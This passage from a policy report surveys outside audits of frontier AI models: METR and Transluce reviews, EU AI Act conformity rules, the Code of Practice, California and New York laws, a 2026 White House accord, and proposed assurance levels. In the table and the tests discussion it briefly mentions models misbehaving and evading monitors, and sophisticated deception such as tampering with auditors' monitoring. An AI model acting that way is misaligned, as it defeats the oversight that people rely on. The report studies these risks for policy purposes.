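The clearest weakness of these reviews is that none had to finish before a company could release a model. METR's November review covered models that Anthropic had in mid-July, and by the time it came out the company had finished training at least two more. Anthropic's policy has the same problem even where it requires outside review. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and has 30 days to comment. By then, the two executives have already approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

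Outside evaluators, including METR and government institutes, sometimes test a model before release. METR did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. But testing a model's capabilities for a few days is a much smaller job than checking a company's whole argument for release.

Money is less of a problem than it was for the auditors in Gujarat, who depended on fees from the plants they inspected. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot either, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. But evaluators still need the companies' permission to come back. A company can withhold that permission as easily as a fee, and an evaluator has little to evaluate without access to the newest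 models.

The companies also choose their own reviewers, and Anthropic's policy has the best safeguards on that choice. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Reviewers should also not depend entirely on such companies for their income and reputation. Since April the Trust has had to approve the choice. These safeguards are weaker than Gujarat's random assignment, which needs a pool of qualified firms, but very few organisations can currently do this work.

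The assessors at OpenAI have mostly been asked whether models misbehave and whether the company's tests and monitors would detect it. As thezvi points out, none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second, longer assessment in early 2027, which should include information on how test results affect release decisions.

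## What do laws and proposed audit standards require?

Outside reviewers are working at OpenAI and Anthropic at the companies' invitation. In autumn 2026, NPR reported that no law required a third party to evaluate frontier models. Most current rules require developers to document how they manage risk and penalize them for lying about it. The only rules that require outside assessment cover some uses of AI in Europe, and they do not apply yet.

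### When the EU lets a provider assess itself

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices and lifts. The others are systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness and identifying people by their faces. A version of the chatbot in the running example would be high-risk if it were sold for ranking job applicants, but the chatbot isn't high-risk just because it sometimes complies with harmful requests.

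Before selling a high-risk system, the provider, usually the company that built it, has to complete a conformity assessment. This checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Article 43, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, determines who does the checking:

- For most uses on the list, including hiring and credit, the provider assesses itself.
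- For biometrics, the provider may assess itself if it has fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to do these assessments.
- Regulated products follow the procedure in their own sector's law, which often requires a notified body for the more dangerous ones.

In a self-assessment, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, examines its technical documentation to see whether the system complies, and confirms that it developed the system as the documentation describes. Nobody outside the development team has to repeat a test.

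A notified body examines the quality system and the documentation, and can get access to the training and test data. It has to run its own tests only if it is not satisfied with the provider's, so a compulsory outside assessment may not include any independent reproduction of the provider's results. The provider usually chooses the notified body, but a public authority fills that role for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum services.

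After the assessment, the provider draws up a declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the requirements. Someone has to sign it and give their name and position. The Act does not require this person to be senior, to work outside the team that built the system or to have read the evidence. The company takes legal responsibility for compliance, so the signer faces much less personal risk than a Qualified Person certifying a batch of medicine. A company that gives regulators or a notified body misleading information faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

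These rules were due to start applying in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The recitals to the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment arrangements.

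If there are still no standards for biometrics in December 2027, providers will need a notified body. That could create a queue, because the notified bodies are late too. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, and the European Commission's *Article 43* page carries a warning that it still shows the earlier text. The three routes above come from the Act as first passed, so a provider should check them against the amended version.

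### Outside evaluators in the Code of Practice

A different part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and has applied since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. The Act does not specify whether the provider's own staff or outsiders must do the testing.

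The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 as one way for companies to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The Code's safety and security chapter requires a company to test its model for each systemic risk and to have qualified, independent external evaluators test it too. The company can skip the external testing if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as another model that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

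The first exception lets the company that builds the model decide whether it needs an outside evaluator. The company must justify that decision in a report to the EU's AI Office, which should discourage the most obvious abuses. The second exception is reasonable in a field with few evaluators, but a company may also get no qualified applicants because its terms are poor, for example if it offers only four days of access and imposes harsh confidentiality rules.

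The Code also divides up responsibility inside the company. A company is presumed to meet this part if it assigns four jobs:

1. A committee of the board oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
2. The executives who run research and product development own the risks their work creates.
3. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and may not also run research or product development.
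4. Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the process is adequate.

This is the clearest separation of duties in any AI rule in force, but it does not require a named person to approve a release and answer for the decision.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that did not sign the Code must still comply with the Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

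### California and New York

California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers. SB 53, the state law that followed, took effect in January 2026 and has no such requirement. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

Each of these companies must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to assess them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply without involving any, as long as it reported this.

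No individual has to attest to anything about a release, but the company may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, though losing such a case would be embarrassing.

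SB 53 also requires a company to follow its own framework. If the framework promises an outside review, skipping the review breaks the law. The company can change the promise, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement to follow the framework could also discourage companies from making firm promises, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires companies to describe their use of outside assessors but does not require them to use any, and it bans materially false statements. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

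### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

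The accord has four layers, so on paper the people who run a company's internal controls are not the only ones who judge them. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models, assigns an internal team to make sure they work, and brings in an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess them. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports.

However, the accord does not require the auditor to test a release candidate or see its results before launch. If the company in the running example has a control that measures the compliance rate before every release, the auditor could confirm that the measurements happen without checking whether the rate is 6% or 12%. The board committee oversees repairs, but the accord does not require anyone to approve a release.

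The accord originally had no deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" for the board committee to meet by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The White House described the auditor's job as monitoring model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If auditors did the monitoring themselves, they would be assessing their own work.

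Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, a legal analysis, notes that the accord has no penalties, no supervising agency and no standards for what an auditor must test. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) adds that it does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, give it a narrow assignment and still keep the pledge. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter definitions, but she is right that the accord leaves these points undefined.

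Elon Musk called the arrangement "grading each other's homework" and said it was better than companies grading only their own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). He is probably right, but the accord leaves the six companies to develop the standards themselves, so the builders will have a large say in what their auditors look for.

### Government review before release

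The executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up the voluntary classified tests of hacking ability, lets the government examine a model for up to a month before its public release, according to PBS (2026). The order may not be read as making the review a licensing or clearance requirement, The Washington Times (2026) reported. An unfavourable result could persuade a company's signatory to delay the release, but the order gives the government no power to stop it.

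Before Trump signed the order, Hatheway argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that a process designed with the companies under review is not independent. The first point is a little too strong, because a reviewer who can't block a release can still give the signatory evidence that the builder missed. But the signatory has to receive the findings and know how the government tested the model. In September a group of organisations asked Trump to publish the testing framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

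The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further by requiring developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Developers that deployed a system without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Like every unfinished bill, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The federal task force on AI is due to publish a report on the technology's risks and opportunities around the start of February, and that report could affect what the next Congress considers.

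### Four levels of assurance

If the law did require an audit, it would have to specify how thorough the audit should be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor saw and how much confidence the auditor's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Time and access | Independence | What the audit could still miss |
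|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the insides of key systems, safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | Accredited auditors, waiting periods between industry and audit jobs, income from several sources | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
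| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Several auditors, paid by someone other than the company; a separate body can inspect the audit | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Completely new methods of evasion |

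Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-1 the best existing practice in January 2026 and expected AAL-2 to become possible during the year. The two higher levels were not yet feasible.

In the running example, an AAL-1 auditor would send its own harmful requests to the model and count the compliant answers. It would have to trust the company's claim that this was the version about to go on sale. An AAL-2 auditor would re-run a sample of the company's tests, use statistical signatures to check that the audited model matches the deployed one, and check the records to see whether the company followed the release gate. An AAL-3 auditor would also see any other versions, such as one with the filters switched off for a large customer.

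That last version is an example of what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which the auditor is right about what it examined but wrong about the company. They describe three other kinds. Someone can relax a filter after the audit, components that are safe separately can become unsafe when an agent chains them together, and a company can protect its public service well but leave its weights easy to steal. They therefore want auditors to look at the whole company. This is a good reason to audit more than one model, but a signatory still needs evidence about the particular candidate, which a favourable report on the whole company does not provide.

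By these definitions, METR's 11-week study of automated research at Anthropic, which used internal data and staff interviews, seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI looks more like AAL-1. Neither fits its level exactly, because METR and Transluce were invited to study particular questions.

The levels are a proposal based on experience in other industries. Nobody has measured how many more problems an AAL-2 audit finds than an AAL-1 audit. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations such as METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI companies, so compulsory audits could bring their employers more business.

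### Objections to compulsory audits

The most serious objection is that the company pays its auditor. The Gujarat trial showed how badly this can distort an audit, and AI auditors have few possible clients. A company can also pay its auditor through another department. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. According to NPR, the two companies' press releases about the evaluation did not mention the possible conflict of interest.

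Brundage and colleagues accept that it is a problem for companies to pay their own auditors. They want companies to disclose financial ties and use standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor. They also propose a body to supervise auditors and withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that has overseen American company auditors since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But they require payment from another source only at AAL-3, which is not available yet. It would be better to start sooner, because paying auditors a fixed fee from a central fund does not require full access to a model's weights, and Gujarat's regulator assigned auditors without any advanced technology.

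A second objection is that too few people can do the work. The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit, Fathom, has pushed for laws to set up independent verification organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the analysis of two-legged safety cases, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with those they assess. Strict independence rules could therefore exclude some of the best auditors.

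Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists in biology or security, so that no single firm needs every skill. Accountants could check whether a company followed its procedures while technical evaluators test the model. The AICPA, a professional body for American accountants, has already announced such a joint service with the company AIUC, which includes quarterly tests of AI agents. This could enlarge the market fairly quickly, but there is a danger that firms will mostly sell the procedural checks, which are easier to staff.

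Others doubt that the tests are good enough for audits. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who contributed to the assurance-level proposal, has milder doubts. She described the situation to NPR as "a mess" and said that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to systems of several agents.

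This is a good reason not to treat a passed audit as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to reject audits, because the company's own tests have the same flaws and the signatory will rely on those tests anyway. An auditor can also check some things that don't depend on the science of evaluation, such as whether the company left out its worst run, whether the tested model is the deployed one and whether anyone overruled a failed check.

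Waiting for an audit can delay a release. Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which tests AI systems' abilities. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so a company that releases a model every two months would always be relying on an audit of an older one. Brundage and colleagues propose a yearly review of slow-changing matters such as governance, a review after each major release or incident, and automatic monitoring of the rest. For the 10% claim, the auditor could approve the witness's method in the yearly review, leaving only the 500 fresh requests to run before launch.

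Compulsory audits might also favour large companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 0.2% of that revenue, while a $450,000 audit would cost a start-up with $10 million in revenue 4.5%. A revenue threshold like California's solves most of this problem, though it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Publicly funding audits of such companies would be better than exempting them.

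### The rules compared

The table sets the rules beside the two assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues recommend for now.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Is self-certification allowed? | Is independent reproduction required? | Must a named person sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most listed high-risk uses | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Yes | No | Yes, the declaration of conformity |
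| EU AI Act, biometrics without full use of standards | Applies from 2 December 2027 | No | Only if the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body | Yes, the declaration of conformity |
| EU Code of Practice | In use; signing is voluntary | Only under the two exceptions | Outsiders must run tests, but need not repeat the company's results | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes | No, but the company must describe its use of outsiders | No |
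| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes | No, but the company must describe its use of outsiders | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Yes; the auditor assesses controls, not releases | No | No |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Yes | No; the government may test if the developer agrees | No |
| AAL-1 | Proposal | Not addressed; the auditor does not approve releases | The auditor runs its own tests | No |
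| AAL-2 | Proposal | Not addressed; the auditor checks whether the company followed its release process | Yes, for a sample of the company's tests | No, but a lead auditor takes responsibility for the audit |
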